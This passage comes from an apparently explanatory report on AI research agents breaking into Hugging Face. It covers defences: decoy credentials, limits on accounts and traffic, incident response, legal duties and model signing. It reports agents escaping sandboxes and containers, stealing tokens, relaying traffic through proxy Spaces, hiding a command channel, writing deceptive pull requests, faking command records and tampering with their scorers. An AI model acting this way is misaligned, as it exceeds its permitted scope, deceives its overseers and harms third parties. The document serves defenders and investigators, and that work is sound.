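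Hugging Face's technical account, which skybrian-links reprints in part, describes the opposite problem: the successful path was "hidden inside the noise" of thousands of failures. Repeated failures help reveal that something is wrong, but they also make it harder to tell which attempts worked.

Another approach is to look for events with no innocent explanation. Miggo points out that workers often start shells for legitimate reasons, so an alert on every shell would overwhelm the staff. But software that fills in a template should never start another program, as it did in July. A tool that tracks which part of an application started a program can flag that event with very few false alarms, or block it. Miggo sells such a tool and tested it successfully on a small copy of the July flaw that it had built itself, but this is weak evidence of how the tool would perform on a busy hub.

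Elastic reports that Hugging Face's responders associate several signs with agents, including repeating a step that has already worked, following a skilful attack with a malformed command, and leaving encryption keys behind. Elastic advises using these signs as context for other alerts instead of blocking on them. That seems right, because honest users' agents also repeat themselves and make pointless requests. Hatagale suggests alerting on activity faster than a human could sustain, but honest users' agents would also trigger that alert on a hub where agent software creates about one in seven new repositories.

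Hatagale's idea for testing a hub's detectors is more useful. Hugging Face has published a replay of the July actions, which a security team could reproduce in a test system to see which action first raises an alert. The team should also run an ordinary day's preview jobs through the same detectors to count false alarms. A detector tuned to July's actions may still miss an intruder who works differently.

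### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential is a fake secret that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. If someone tries it, the service refuses the request and raises an alert. Harmless activity hardly ever triggers this alert, so decoy credentials largely avoid the base-rate problem.

The idea of planting decoy credentials is older than AI agents. *PHANTOM* (2026) describes an early design by Juels and Rivest, in which a service stores false passwords along with each user's real one. A thief who cracks them can't tell which is real, and risks setting off an alarm by guessing. *PHANTOM* criticises later tools for producing decoys that don't adapt to the organisation using them, and proposes generating decoys that match the organisation's internal names and habits. A hub has an advantage because it issues its own access tokens and can make decoys in exactly the same format.

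Where a hub plants a decoy affects how many false alarms it causes. Researchers search public datasets for leaked secrets and test whether they work. Truffle Security, for example, tested hundreds of thousands of secrets. Honest researchers would therefore trigger a decoy in a public dataset too. A decoy in a processing worker's settings would cause far fewer false alarms, because the preview software would never use it.

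The July agents would probably have tried a decoy key. They tested the 14 user tokens they found, and one agent checked cloud storage keys taken from a worker and told the others they were valid. The first worker revealed its settings more than 11 hours before any agent ran a command on a worker. A decoy key among those settings could have alerted Hugging Face during that time, if an agent had tried it and the alert had paged someone.

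Research on whether agents generally fall for decoys is recent and points in different directions:

- *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that attacking agents can recognise honeypots, which are fake systems built to attract intruders, and that one project let its agents skip any machine they suspected.
- *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites a finding by Prinos and colleagues that agents keep acting on traps even after saying they have recognised them.
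- *Optional Traps* (2026) observes that few studies compare decoys with an equally well-secured system that has none. Without that comparison, researchers can't tell whether the decoys stopped an attack or the other defences did.

The first two findings can both be true, since recognising a trap and avoiding it are separate abilities. Both concern honeypots and traps in general. A fake password may be harder to recognise than a fake server, because an agent has little to examine before trying the password.

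Decoys can be more effective against large groups of agents, because any one agent can trigger them. If each of 20 agents independently has a 90% chance of leaving a decoy alone, there is only a 12% chance that all of them will. But copies of one model tend to make similar judgments, and an agent that recognises the trap can warn the others, as agents on the July message board could have done.

Some defenders plant hidden instructions to confuse an attacking agent or make it reveal itself. *Say Shibboleth* points out that developers increasingly train models to resist such instructions, so this method may become less effective. Decoy credentials should stay effective longer because almost any intruder wants credentials.

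A decoy can also trigger an automatic response. *Optional Traps* studies agents that face both decoy credentials and a system that revokes access after an alert. On a hub, if someone used a decoy from a worker's settings, the system could immediately disable the real credentials stored beside it. This would interrupt previews, but that is a small harm compared with losing a cluster. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* instead tests sending a confirmed attacker's later requests to an isolated copy of the application, where defenders can watch the attacker without risking the original.

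OpenAI plans to add decoys to its own research systems. Decoys are easy enough to set up that they are worth adding to a hub now, but an intruder can get in without touching one, so an untouched decoy is weak evidence that a system is safe.

### How intruders use public repositories and Spaces

The July agents also used Hugging Face to attack the platform itself and other targets. Much of this activity looked like ordinary use, because the agents created repositories, uploaded files and ran applications.

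OpenAI's agents had already set up a proxy Space with a stranger's access token in May. A proxy fetches web pages on a user's behalf, so the destination site receives the proxy's address instead of the user's. OpenAI says the Space was published at 20:49 UTC on May 26. Five minutes later, the agents used it to run a Google search for a file they wanted. At 21:08, they used a second stranger's account to set up another proxy, sending the instructions through the first one. A review the next morning would have been too late to prevent the search or the second proxy.

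Hatagale recommends that the hub remove open proxies, such as the Space that the agents used as a relay in July. Honest developers can also use proxies, so the hub may have to judge each one by how people use it.

Traffic to the public dataset that carried commands to the workers formed a clearer pattern. The agents' program fetched the same small file every five seconds, or 17,280 times a day for each worker that ran continuously, and uploaded results to the same dataset. A preview worker should never read or change a dataset unrelated to its current job, so comparing each worker's requests with the job queue could have revealed the channel quickly. This check is also harder to evade than one based on request frequency, which an intruder can easily reduce.

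Agents used other public repositories to store tools and stolen material. HiddenLayer catalogued 544 objects and retrieved 510 of them from two of these repositories. According to SC Media, the retrieved objects included four programs for controlling compromised machines and a file with 55 configuration records from a Hugging Face cluster.

The repositories also held working credentials that any visitor could have copied. One was a temporary Amazon cloud credential, issued just after 18:00 on July 11 and valid until 00:13 the next morning. The agents posted it two to three hours after it was issued, which left at least three hours for a stranger to use it. Another was a database password with no expiry date.

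Deleting the repositories did not remove every copy of the files. Hugging Face had sent them to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service whose subscribers can still download them. This is a good reason to rotate every secret that appears in a public repository, even briefly.

Hugging Face emails publishers when its scanner finds leaked secrets, but this is little use when the publisher is the intruder. If the scanner recognises one of the hub's own production credentials in a public repository, it should page the security team, because there is hardly ever an innocent explanation. The agents evaded some scanning by compressing and scrambling what they stored. noze reports that a simple search of the July logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered after working out the encoding.

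Alerts based on traffic volume can also miss small transfers. Hugging Face (2025) described an alert for unusually high traffic through the gateway that connects its cloud machines to outside networks. This alert could reveal someone copying terabytes of data, but a list of passwords takes up almost no space. Even the CyberGym archive that agents hid in a public dataset was only 16 MB, smaller than many ordinary model files.

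### Limits on accounts, uploads and outbound traffic

A hub can make this misuse harder by limiting what accounts may do, but such limits are difficult to set because honest automated users also create repositories quickly, upload often and contact outside services.

Restrictions on new accounts work best against spam. The attackers behind 3,501 fake game-cheat Spaces had just registered, so a low limit on how many Spaces a new account can publish would have slowed them considerably. The limit would have done little against OpenAI's agents, which used established users' tokens in both May and July. It becomes more useful if the hub also revokes leaked tokens quickly, because intruders then have to open their own accounts.

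Controls on new accounts also hinder genuine newcomers, such as a class of students who all register and publish on the same morning. The hub could let new users publish files immediately but delay access to the features most useful to intruders, such as automatic previews and outbound connections from Spaces.

Commit-rate checks flag accounts or repositories that make commits (saved sets of changes) unusually often. The objects in HiddenLayer's catalogue arrived over 8 hours and 36 minutes, or about one every 57 seconds across the two repositories. That is fast for a person but normal for a program that saves a model's progress during training or publishes weather readings as they come in. A strict limit would block many such programs, and an intruder could stay below it by putting more files into each commit.

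A high commit rate is more useful as one signal among several than as a reason to block an account. It is stronger evidence of misuse if the account is new or the uploads come from an address its owner has never used. If the hub needs a firm limit to protect its machines, it can tell programs how long to wait before retrying, so that a well-written upload script slows down instead of failing. It can also give known automated builds a higher limit, although anyone who takes over such a build gets that limit too.

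Limits on outbound connections from Spaces would have been more effective against the May relays. A Space's owner could list the outside services the application needs, and the hub would block everything else. A translation app might need only one company's servers, whereas a proxy has to reach any address its user requests. The hub would have to require the owner's passkey to change the list, because otherwise an agent with a stolen write token could add more destinations.

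Many existing Spaces would stop working until their owners listed the sites they need to contact, and some owners can't do that. A broken-link checker or a research agent that browses the web, for example, has to contact sites its developer can't know in advance. The hub could exempt these Spaces on request and require visitors to sign in before using them. People who use them from scripts would then need an access token, but the hub could suspend the account of anyone who used a Space as a relay.

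## Investigating, removing the intruder and warning others

Hugging Face cut off the July agents on July 13 but didn't learn who had been running them until July 20. In the meantime, its staff had to remove whatever the agents had left behind, work out what they had read or changed, and warn anyone who might be affected.

### Containing the intruder without losing evidence

Responders first have to stop the intruder from going further. They can switch off the program that let the intruder in, disconnect compromised machines or revoke stolen credentials. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) reports that shutting down the vulnerable preview component interrupted the agents' progress. A hub can do this early, since users lose previews for a while but can still download files. The shutdown would not have ended the July intrusion by itself, because the agents already had credentials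 for other systems.

Switching off a machine can destroy evidence, because its memory may hold the only copy of an encryption key or of the intruder's program. Responders try to disconnect the machine from the network and copy its memory and disk before shutting it down. Containers need extra care because cluster software usually deletes a container's files along with the container.

Some of Hugging Face's best evidence came from the logs of the hijacked application on Modal. Schneier quotes the company as saying that it retrieved the logs while it was still stopping the intrusion, then matched the commands in them to its own records. If someone had wiped the application first, investigators would have known much less about what the agents tried.

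OpenAI did not copy the agents' message board until July 20. By July 19, agents had administrator access to the cluster that ran the package store, so they may have been able to edit or delete messages before OpenAI copied them. Wijk and colleagues think this is unlikely but could not rule it out. By contrast, OpenAI's responders preserved the files that agents had stored on an outside service before removing them from public view.

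### Removing footholds and rebuilding machines

A foothold is anything that lets an intruder return, such as a program that restarts itself, a new administrator account or a device enrolled in the private network. Removing footholds one at a time works only if responders find them all. On July 20, OpenAI shut down six containers that agents had created, and it disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages. It reported that all work involving the research model's family had stopped by July 23, then found another version still running on July 29.

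Rebuilding is safer because it doesn't require a complete list of the intruder's changes. Responders erase the machine and reinstall it from a clean image, a stored copy of its software that they have good reason to trust. They also have to fix the original flaw and look for similar ones. OpenAI blocked the known flaw when it rebuilt its package store, but agents reached the internet through another flaw less than 47 hours after the store came back online.

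In its July notice, Hugging Face said it had rebuilt "the compromised nodes". Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident, describes a much larger rebuild in an article for SANS, a security training organisation. He reports that the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because responders couldn't tell scattered benchmark code from real rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's control of a machine). Hugging Face's response team reviewed the post-mortem, which makes the figure more credible, but Lee doesn't say whether he means a third of the machines, the clusters or something else.

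Replacing suspicious machines is often more practical than examining them, even if some were clean. A cluster can usually start a replacement node in minutes, while a careful examination may take days and still be inconclusive. Databases are harder to replace because responders have to keep the data and check it for changes.

### Why "no evidence of tampering" is a weaker claim

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces. If the agents had never had permission to change those files, the company could have made a stronger claim that didn't depend on how well it had searched.

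Suppose that before the investigation there is a probability p that the intruder altered something, and that the investigation would detect an alteration with probability d. If investigators find nothing, and they never mistake a harmless file for an altered one, the probability that the intruder altered something is

p(1-d)/(1-pd)

Suppose there is a 10% probability that the intruder altered something. If a search that would detect 90% of alterations finds nothing, that probability falls to 1.1%. If the search would detect only half, it falls to 5.3%. If the intruder had no write access by any route, the probability is close to zero however poor the search is.

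| Finding | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|
| The intruder had no write access | Investigators may have missed a credential or another route |
| Files match a trusted record from before the break-in | The record may be incomplete, or the intruder may have altered it |
| Logs show no unauthorised changes | Some logs may be missing, or may not record that kind of change |
| Investigators found no evidence of tampering | The answer depends on what they checked |

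*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the agents could change Hugging Face's private source code, and they also held 14 users' write tokens. The company's finding about its packages and container images is fairly strong because it compared them with their expected digests. In its July notice, the company doesn't explain how it checked millions of public repositories. Changes made with a user's token normally appear in a repository's history, so it could at least have checked the 14 accounts closely.

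According to OpenAI's report, an agent "repurposed" a public dataset repository to hold private data it had taken, which complicates the claim about public datasets. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the repository belonged to a user or the agents had created it. If it belonged to a user, the agent changed a public dataset, though perhaps only by adding files.

Careful findings also tend to become broader when others repeat them. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that Hugging Face found no changes made to a database from the machines it examined, which is narrower than finding that nobody changed it. Lee wrote that, according to Hugging Face, no user data was taken, but OpenAI later reported that an agent had downloaded a 731 MB private file from a user's account.

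Hugging Face revised its account as the investigation continued. On July 16 it was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customers. Its July 27 timeline identified the five customer datasets. It later replaced a statement that these datasets contained answers with a more cautious one, that they appeared to be connected to the benchmarks. Dubach argues that such corrections are a normal part of an investigation as long as the company dates them. That seems right, because a company that waits until it is certain will warn people too late.

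### Reading 17,000 events with language models

Dubach adds up the daily totals in Hugging Face's timeline and gets 17,613 recorded actions. A person who spent two minutes reviewing each would need about 590 hours. Hugging Face gave the log to agents built on language models, which reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials involved and tried to separate real damage from distractions. The company says this took hours instead of days.

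According to Intelliway, the agents' logs contained the key to their encrypted material. Decrypting that material was probably the most valuable part of the analysis, because it revealed the many exposed secrets that a simple search had missed, and staff couldn't rotate credentials they didn't know the agents had taken.

Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but their providers' safety filters blocked the requests. The logs were full of working attack commands, and the company concluded that the filters couldn't distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. It didn't name the providers.

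OpenAI describes its filters as systems that stop potentially dangerous cyber tasks from reaching its models. Such filters are useful because a criminal might ask a model for help repairing a failed attack. However, that request might contain the same commands as one from a defender trying to understand the attack, and a filter that processes only the text cannot reliably distinguish the two. Hugging Face said that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

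The filters also obstructed Wijk and colleagues, investigators whom OpenAI had invited into its offices, when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to study the July transcripts. OpenAI then gave them a version of the model without the cyber filters. They describe this version as crucial to their work.

Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Intelliway reports that the team used a quantized version, which stores weights less precisely to save memory. Running the model locally also kept the attack logs, and the credentials in them, inside the company.

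### What providers offer defenders now

OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that it had added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which lets defenders make more use of its models for security work. It encouraged other defenders to apply. The security company PromptArmor says Anthropic has a similar programme, but doubts that these programmes fully solve the problem. They often cover only some of a provider's models, so the newest one may not be available.

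A company that applies for access during a break-in may have to wait for approval. Even with approval, it would have to send logs that may contain working passwords to an outside provider. Lee advises testing a capable open-weight model in advance instead of relying on an exception process as a fallback. A hub could do this by giving the model logs from an old incident and checking whether it finds what the staff found.

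Commercial models are usually stronger, so a team could still use one for difficult questions after removing the secrets from the logs. But the team should be able to complete the basic investigation without one.

### How far to trust an AI analyst

Hugging Face has not published an error rate for its analysis. Wijk and colleagues give more detail about theirs, which used about $400,000 worth of GPT-5.6 Sol. That is about $300 per transcript, although they spent some of the money on analysing messages.

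The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and their reports were often hard to understand and failed to highlight the most important findings. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the researchers didn't notice the omission for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for faked command records missed several cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board.

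Some of the errors concerned judgement. One of the July agents had opened a malicious pull request at Hugging Face and given the change an innocent-sounding description. The analysis agent that summarised this episode didn't make clear that the pull request was malicious and deceptive, so someone who read only the summary could have been misled about one of the more serious actions in the case.

The results also depended on how the researchers framed a question. Under a strict definition, at least 20% of agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were about 50%, but they used looser criteria that included some other ways of tampering with the scorer.

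The researchers chose 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They also tested their reconstructed times against 20 exact ones from OpenAI. These checks support their figures for how much of the activity they saw and when it happened more strongly than they support their account of the agents' goals. They believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but no human team could have read the material in six days.

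Hugging Face's task was easier to check in some respects, because staff can see whether decrypted text is readable and test whether a suspected password works. Deciding which actions were distractions is more like the work that went wrong for Wijk and colleagues. An agent's own transcript cannot be the only evidence of what it did.

A hub can let these models add credentials to the list for rotation, but a person should approve any removals. If a model wrongly lists a credential as stolen, staff waste a little time replacing it, whereas wrongly clearing one may leave an intruder with access.

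### The week before the companies made the connection

For a week after Hugging Face ended the intrusion, neither company knew that they were investigating the same agents.

| Date | What Hugging Face did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| July 13 | Cut off the agents | Had not yet noticed the attack |
| July 16 | Published its notice, without knowing which model was responsible | |
| July 17 | | Asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data |
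| July 19 | | Investigated an alert about its own systems |
| July 20 | Confirmed that it had already rotated two of the credentials OpenAI had found | Reported finding Hugging Face credentials, and realised its agents were probably responsible |
| July 21 | | Announced its involvement publicly |

The dates for OpenAI come from its August report. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts the first contact on July 16, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. Either way, OpenAI first approached Hugging Face as a possible victim of the attack.

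The evidence for a faster answer may already have existed. When the companies spoke on July 20, Hugging Face reported that its investigation had found the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's package store and the same outside storage account that OpenAI had just identified. Other organisations can search their own records for such details, which security teams call indicators.

If Hugging Face had found the hostname by July 17 and mentioned it then, OpenAI could have made the connection three days earlier. Investigators may not have decoded the relevant material by then. An earlier connection wouldn't have protected Hugging Face, which had already cut off the agents, but it might have led OpenAI to stop its tests before agents broke out of a container in its own research systems on July 19.

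Hugging Face's public notice contained no indicators of compromise. Companies often withhold these because publishing them can alert an intruder or wrongly implicate the owner of a hijacked machine, but they can still share them privately. For stolen tokens, companies can exchange digests, which let both sides look for a match without revealing the tokens. This works for long random tokens but not for ordinary passwords, because someone could guess a password and test it against the digest.

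A named contact would also help. Dubach recommends that whoever is responsible for an AI test have a tested way to reach an affected outsider. The victim also needs a way to reach someone with authority to stop the test. On July 13 Hugging Face didn't know which laboratory to call, but it could have sent the same short list of indicators to the security contact at every large AI developer. Each company could quickly check a hostname against its own records.

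### Reporting duties in the EU and the US

Legal deadlines vary with the kind of company and harm. The law firm Foley Hoag considers the notification and liability questions in this case unprecedented (*When AI Becomes The Hacker*, 2026).

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation must tell the regulator about a personal data breach within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. Hugging Face's duties would depend largely on whether the search records, internal messages and credentials that the agents read could identify or harm anyone.

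The EU's NIS2 directive covers cloud providers, among others. It requires them to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. A hub that runs customers' models on its machines could well count as a cloud provider, depending on its size, its services and how national law applies the directive.

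The EU's AI Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. These include incidents that cause death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. It is unclear whether the July intrusion caused enough harm to qualify, or how the duty applies to an internal research model that OpenAI never offered to customers.

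The US has no single equivalent:

- Companies listed on a US stock exchange must generally disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI was listed in July.
- Every state has a breach notification law, but these laws mostly cover particular kinds of personal information, such as identity numbers and bank details. Stolen source code or cloud keys may not trigger them.
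- A 2022 federal law directs CISA to set a 72-hour reporting deadline for operators of critical infrastructure.
- California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but the definition mostly requires death, injury or an increased risk of catastrophe.

These rules mainly require reports to regulators, investors or affected people. They would not clearly have required Hugging Face to send indicators to AI laboratories, or required OpenAI to check whether its agents were responsible. Hugging Face did report the intrusion to law enforcement.

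### Who is liable when agents break in

In August, Schneier asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compared the case to the Morris worm, a program that spread across much of the early internet after Robert Morris, a graduate student, released it in 1988. A jury convicted Morris. An appeals court then ruled that prosecutors had to prove he intended to access computers without permission, but not that he intended to damage them.

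The comparison is useful because both cases involved an experiment that got out of control. But Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI's staff told their agents to attack only a test target, so prosecutors would have to show that someone at the company intended the wider access. The prosecutors' best evidence might be that staff knew in June that agents were reaching other systems and let the test continue. That looks more like recklessness than intent, as one of Schneier's readers argued in reply.

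A civil claim for negligence would avoid this problem, because the victim would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that this caused a loss. The warnings OpenAI missed and the cost of rebuilding Hugging Face's machines would both be directly relevant. OpenAI could reply that weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems increased the damage. Hugging Face's chief executive has publicly thanked OpenAI for its collaboration.

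State officials have been more confrontational. Reuters' *Alabama launches probe into OpenAI after Hugging Face breach* describes an August investigation into whether OpenAI had violated consumer protection law. Alabama and other states had already jointly demanded that the company stop such tests until it could control them. Clough (2026) reports in *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* that in September, members of a US Senate subcommittee sent OpenAI's chief executive questions about the break-in.

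California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack on November 16. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state alleges unfair competition, partly through misleading statements about safety, and a public nuisance, which means harm to a community or a considerable number of people. Neither claim requires the state to prove that OpenAI intended to hack anyone. OpenAI told CBS News that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

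The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If a court counted each of the roughly 700 agents as one violation, the two named defendants would owe $3.5 million in total. That is small for a company of OpenAI's size, so the court-ordered changes would probably matter more.

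California's attorney general called the July attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* explains that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but not all of these incidents were necessarily successful attacks. The complaint says OpenAI had made 27 of them public.

The complaint also alleges that on September 20, after OpenAI had announced its new safeguards, an agent left its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. The state says that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before a person intervened. If that is accurate, OpenAI had become much faster at detecting an escape but was still slow to stop one.

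## Protecting downloaders from altered files

Hugging Face found no sign that the July agents had altered users' public files. A later intruder with similar access might alter some, and so might someone who steals a single publisher's write token. People who download models can check for altered files themselves, and some of the checks work even if the intruder controls the hub.

Suppose a company downloads the newest version of a model every night, and an intruder replaces the model for two hours before restoring the original. If the intruder picks the time at random, the company has a 1 in 12 chance of downloading the altered copy. The company would then run that copy until the following night, long after the model's page looked normal. If the model had 7.2 million downloads a month, like the most popular of the recent pickle models on Hugging Face, users would download about 20,000 altered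 copies in those two hours.

An attack can also succeed when files are replaced for a much shorter time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* describes a flaw in Hugging Face's `diffusers` library, which checked a model's configuration in one request and fetched the files in another about 0.3 seconds later. The security company Zafran pointed out that if an intruder briefly altered a popular repository, the change would fall between the two requests for some downloaders. Hugging Face fixed the flaw in May 2026.

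### Exact versions and hashes

Pinning a download means requesting one exact version of a repository instead of the newest. Each version on Hugging Face has an identifier, a long string that Git computes from the files and their history. If the company's program requests the old version by its identifier, it keeps receiving that version throughout the two hours.

The company has to pin to the identifier itself. A tag (a readable label such as "v2") is less safe, because someone with write access can point it at different files.

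Pinning also relies on the hub to return the right files. An intruder who controlled the hub's servers could return altered files for the old identifier, and a program that didn't recompute the identifier would accept them. According to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026), enforcing a pinned version requires either a registry that cannot rewrite its history or a local copy of the files. A local copy also helps if the publisher deletes the repository.

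A cryptographic hash, or digest, is a fingerprint of a file's contents. Any change to the file changes the hash, and with modern methods nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. If the company saved the hash when it first approved the model, it can recompute the hash after each download and reject any file whose hash differs, even if the hub has been compromised.

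The company has to keep the saved hash somewhere the intruder can't change. If it reads the expected hash from the model's page on the night of the download, the intruder may have replaced the hash along with the file. The saved hash also has to come from a genuine file. A company that first saved the hash during the two hours would accept the altered model from then on and reject the real one.

Neither check suits a company that wants to download new versions automatically, because it can't know the hash of a file that doesn't exist yet. It could instead wait until its own program has seen the same new version on the hub for two days. The company would then avoid the two-hour replacement, but it would also get genuine fixes two days late. If the intruder left the altered file in place, the delay would help only if someone noticed before the two days were up.

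### How model signing works

A digital signature lets the company accept new versions while checking who published them. As with signed tokens, the publisher signs with a private key, and the company checks the signature with the matching public key.

In April 2025, Google (2025) announced the first stable version of a library for signing models, which it had developed with Nvidia and HiddenLayer through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). A common format followed in June, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry coalition on AI security, explains the process:

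1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the model and lists the hashes in a manifest.
2. It signs the manifest, and the publisher distributes the signature with the model.
3. The downloader's software checks that the signature is valid and belongs to a publisher the downloader has chosen to trust.
4. It recomputes the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest.

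One signature over the whole list prevents anyone from combining files from different versions. A user who needs only the safetensors copy of a model can still check that file alone.

A private key that a publisher keeps for years can leak. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes an alternative that uses its open-source signing service. The publisher logs in with an existing account and receives a short-lived certificate that ties the signature to that identity. Sigstore also records the signature in a public log, which the publisher can check for signatures it didn't make.

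CoSAI claims that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious or compromised hub altering a model. This is true only if the publisher's signing identity doesn't depend on the hub. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Kaggle that automatically signs each model at upload using the uploader's Kaggle identity. Publishers don't have to change how they work, which should help adoption. But an intruder who uploads through a stolen account also gets a valid signature, and one who controlled Kaggle's login system could probably sign as any user. The log would contain those signatures, but the publisher is unlikely to notice them and warn the company within two hours.

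Nvidia has signed all of its own models in its NGC model catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It tells users to download the model, the signature and the certificate for checking the signature from NGC. An intruder who controlled the catalogue might therefore be able to replace all three. Users can reduce this risk by saving the certificate in advance.

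### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that someone with the publisher's key or identity signed these exact files, but not that the model is safe. If someone had tampered with the training data, the publisher would sign the resulting model in good faith. An insider could also alter the model between training and publication, so CoSAI recommends signing at both points.

Anyone who steals the publisher's signing identity can also use it to sign, as agents did in July with the key they stole from OpenAI's package store. A model signed with a stolen key would pass the company's check until the company learned of the theft and stopped trusting the key.

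### Records of how a file was built

A build record is a signed statement of the process and materials that produced a file. If an intruder uses a stolen write token to upload an altered model, the model will lack a record from the publisher's usual build system, so a company downloading it can reject it. This works only if the build system is uncompromised and its operators are honest, because whoever controls the system can have it sign a false record. Trusted publishing links an upload to a named build, but it doesn't give downloaders a list of what went into the model.

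Repeating the build gives stronger evidence. If an independent party gets an identical file from the same materials, nobody has to take the original builder's word for it. This works well for ordinary software. Liu and Tsai (2026) report in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that over 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux, passed continuous tests of this kind.

Downloaders are much harder to protect when they run models on their own computers. These models are often quantized copies in the GGUF format, usually made by someone other than the original developer. The developer's signature covers the full-size weights but not the copy. Someone dishonest could insert a backdoor while making the copy, then sign it with their own valid signature.

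Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, and none recorded enough for an outsider to rebuild the file exactly. This was partly inevitable because GGUF has no field for the build environment, such as the compiler and its settings. The researchers also tried to rebuild files from four repositories whose publishers had disclosed an unusual amount of detail. They could not reproduce any of the common 4-bit files from the published information alone. When they supplied two missing settings, 7 of 8 files matched bit for bit on x86, the usual type of PC processor.

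Missing information therefore seems to be the main obstacle, at least for recent files. One compiler setting made the output identical across all the tested machines and raised a standard measure of prediction error by only 0.06%. Exact matches matter because an attacker can hide a small, targeted change among harmless rounding differences. An exact rebuild would still copy any backdoor in the original weights.

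The table applies each check to the two-hour replacement.

| Check | Intruder has the publisher's write token | Intruder controls the hub | Who must be honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The company may install the altered model | The same | The hub and everyone who can write to the repository |
| Pinned version | The company keeps the old version | The company may receive altered files | The hub, and the publisher of the pinned version |
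| Hash saved earlier | The company rejects the altered model | The same | Whoever supplied the file when the company saved the hash |
| Signature with the publisher's own key | The company rejects the altered model | The same | Everyone who can use the key |
| Signature that the hub adds at upload | The company accepts the altered model | The company probably accepts it | The hub, and everyone who can upload from the account |
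| Build record | The company rejects the altered model, unless the intruder can also run the build | The same | The build system and its operators |
| Independent rebuild | The company rejects the altered model | The same | The rebuilder, and whoever made the original weights |

Rejecting a download costs the company very little, since it can continue to use the previous night's copy.

### Reused and look-alike names

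Programs usually request a Hugging Face model by its account name and model name. *Model Namespace Reuse*, from Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes how anyone could register the name of a closed account, recreate the old model's address and supply different files to every program that still used it. The problem affected thousands of open-source projects, as well as Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry.

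Moving a model to a new account before closing the old one doesn't fully protect people who still download from the old address. The hub redirects their requests to the new account, but SC Media reports that the redirect stops once a stranger re-registers the old account name and uploads a model with the same name. Downloads can keep working throughout, so users have less reason to become suspicious.

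A pinned download would fail safely in this case, because the stranger's repository wouldn't contain the version it requested. A saved hash or a signature from the publisher's own key would also expose the change. A signature tied only to the hub's account name might not, because the stranger now owns that name. The hub could prevent the problem by never reissuing the names of deleted accounts, or at least of accounts whose models people still download.

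Look-alike names are harder to deal with because the user chooses the wrong repository from the start. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a case JFrog investigated in November. An AI agent published a fake model called "llama-3.2-1b-tuned" that contained a program for stealing credentials. The program ran on the agent's own machine 14 seconds after the upload and published the agent's secrets. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published another malicious model, and Hugging Face gave no warning about it. The hub disabled all 13 of the campaign's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

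If a user picks a malicious look-alike, pinning its version or saving its hash only ensures that they keep getting the same malicious file. The publisher can also sign the file under a real but unfamiliar identity, so a signature check helps only if the user has specified whose signature to accept. A company can do this with a list of approved publishers, but someone browsing search results for a small model probably won't.

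### Substituted files in caches

If a company's internal package store fetched the altered model during the two hours, it might keep supplying its cached copy for days after the publisher's page was back to normal. An intruder can also attack the cache directly and leave the publisher's copy untouched.

OpenAI's agents substituted a container image in the company's Artifactory store during an attack that began on July 9. They exploited a flaw (CVE-2026-66384) that made the store interpret one request in two ways. The store fetched an image from a repository the agents controlled, but saved it under the name of a trusted CyberGym image. OpenAI says the agent behind the attack was trying to get its test target to run the substitute, which would have given it control of the target and let it complete its task. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any workload had downloaded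 or run the image.

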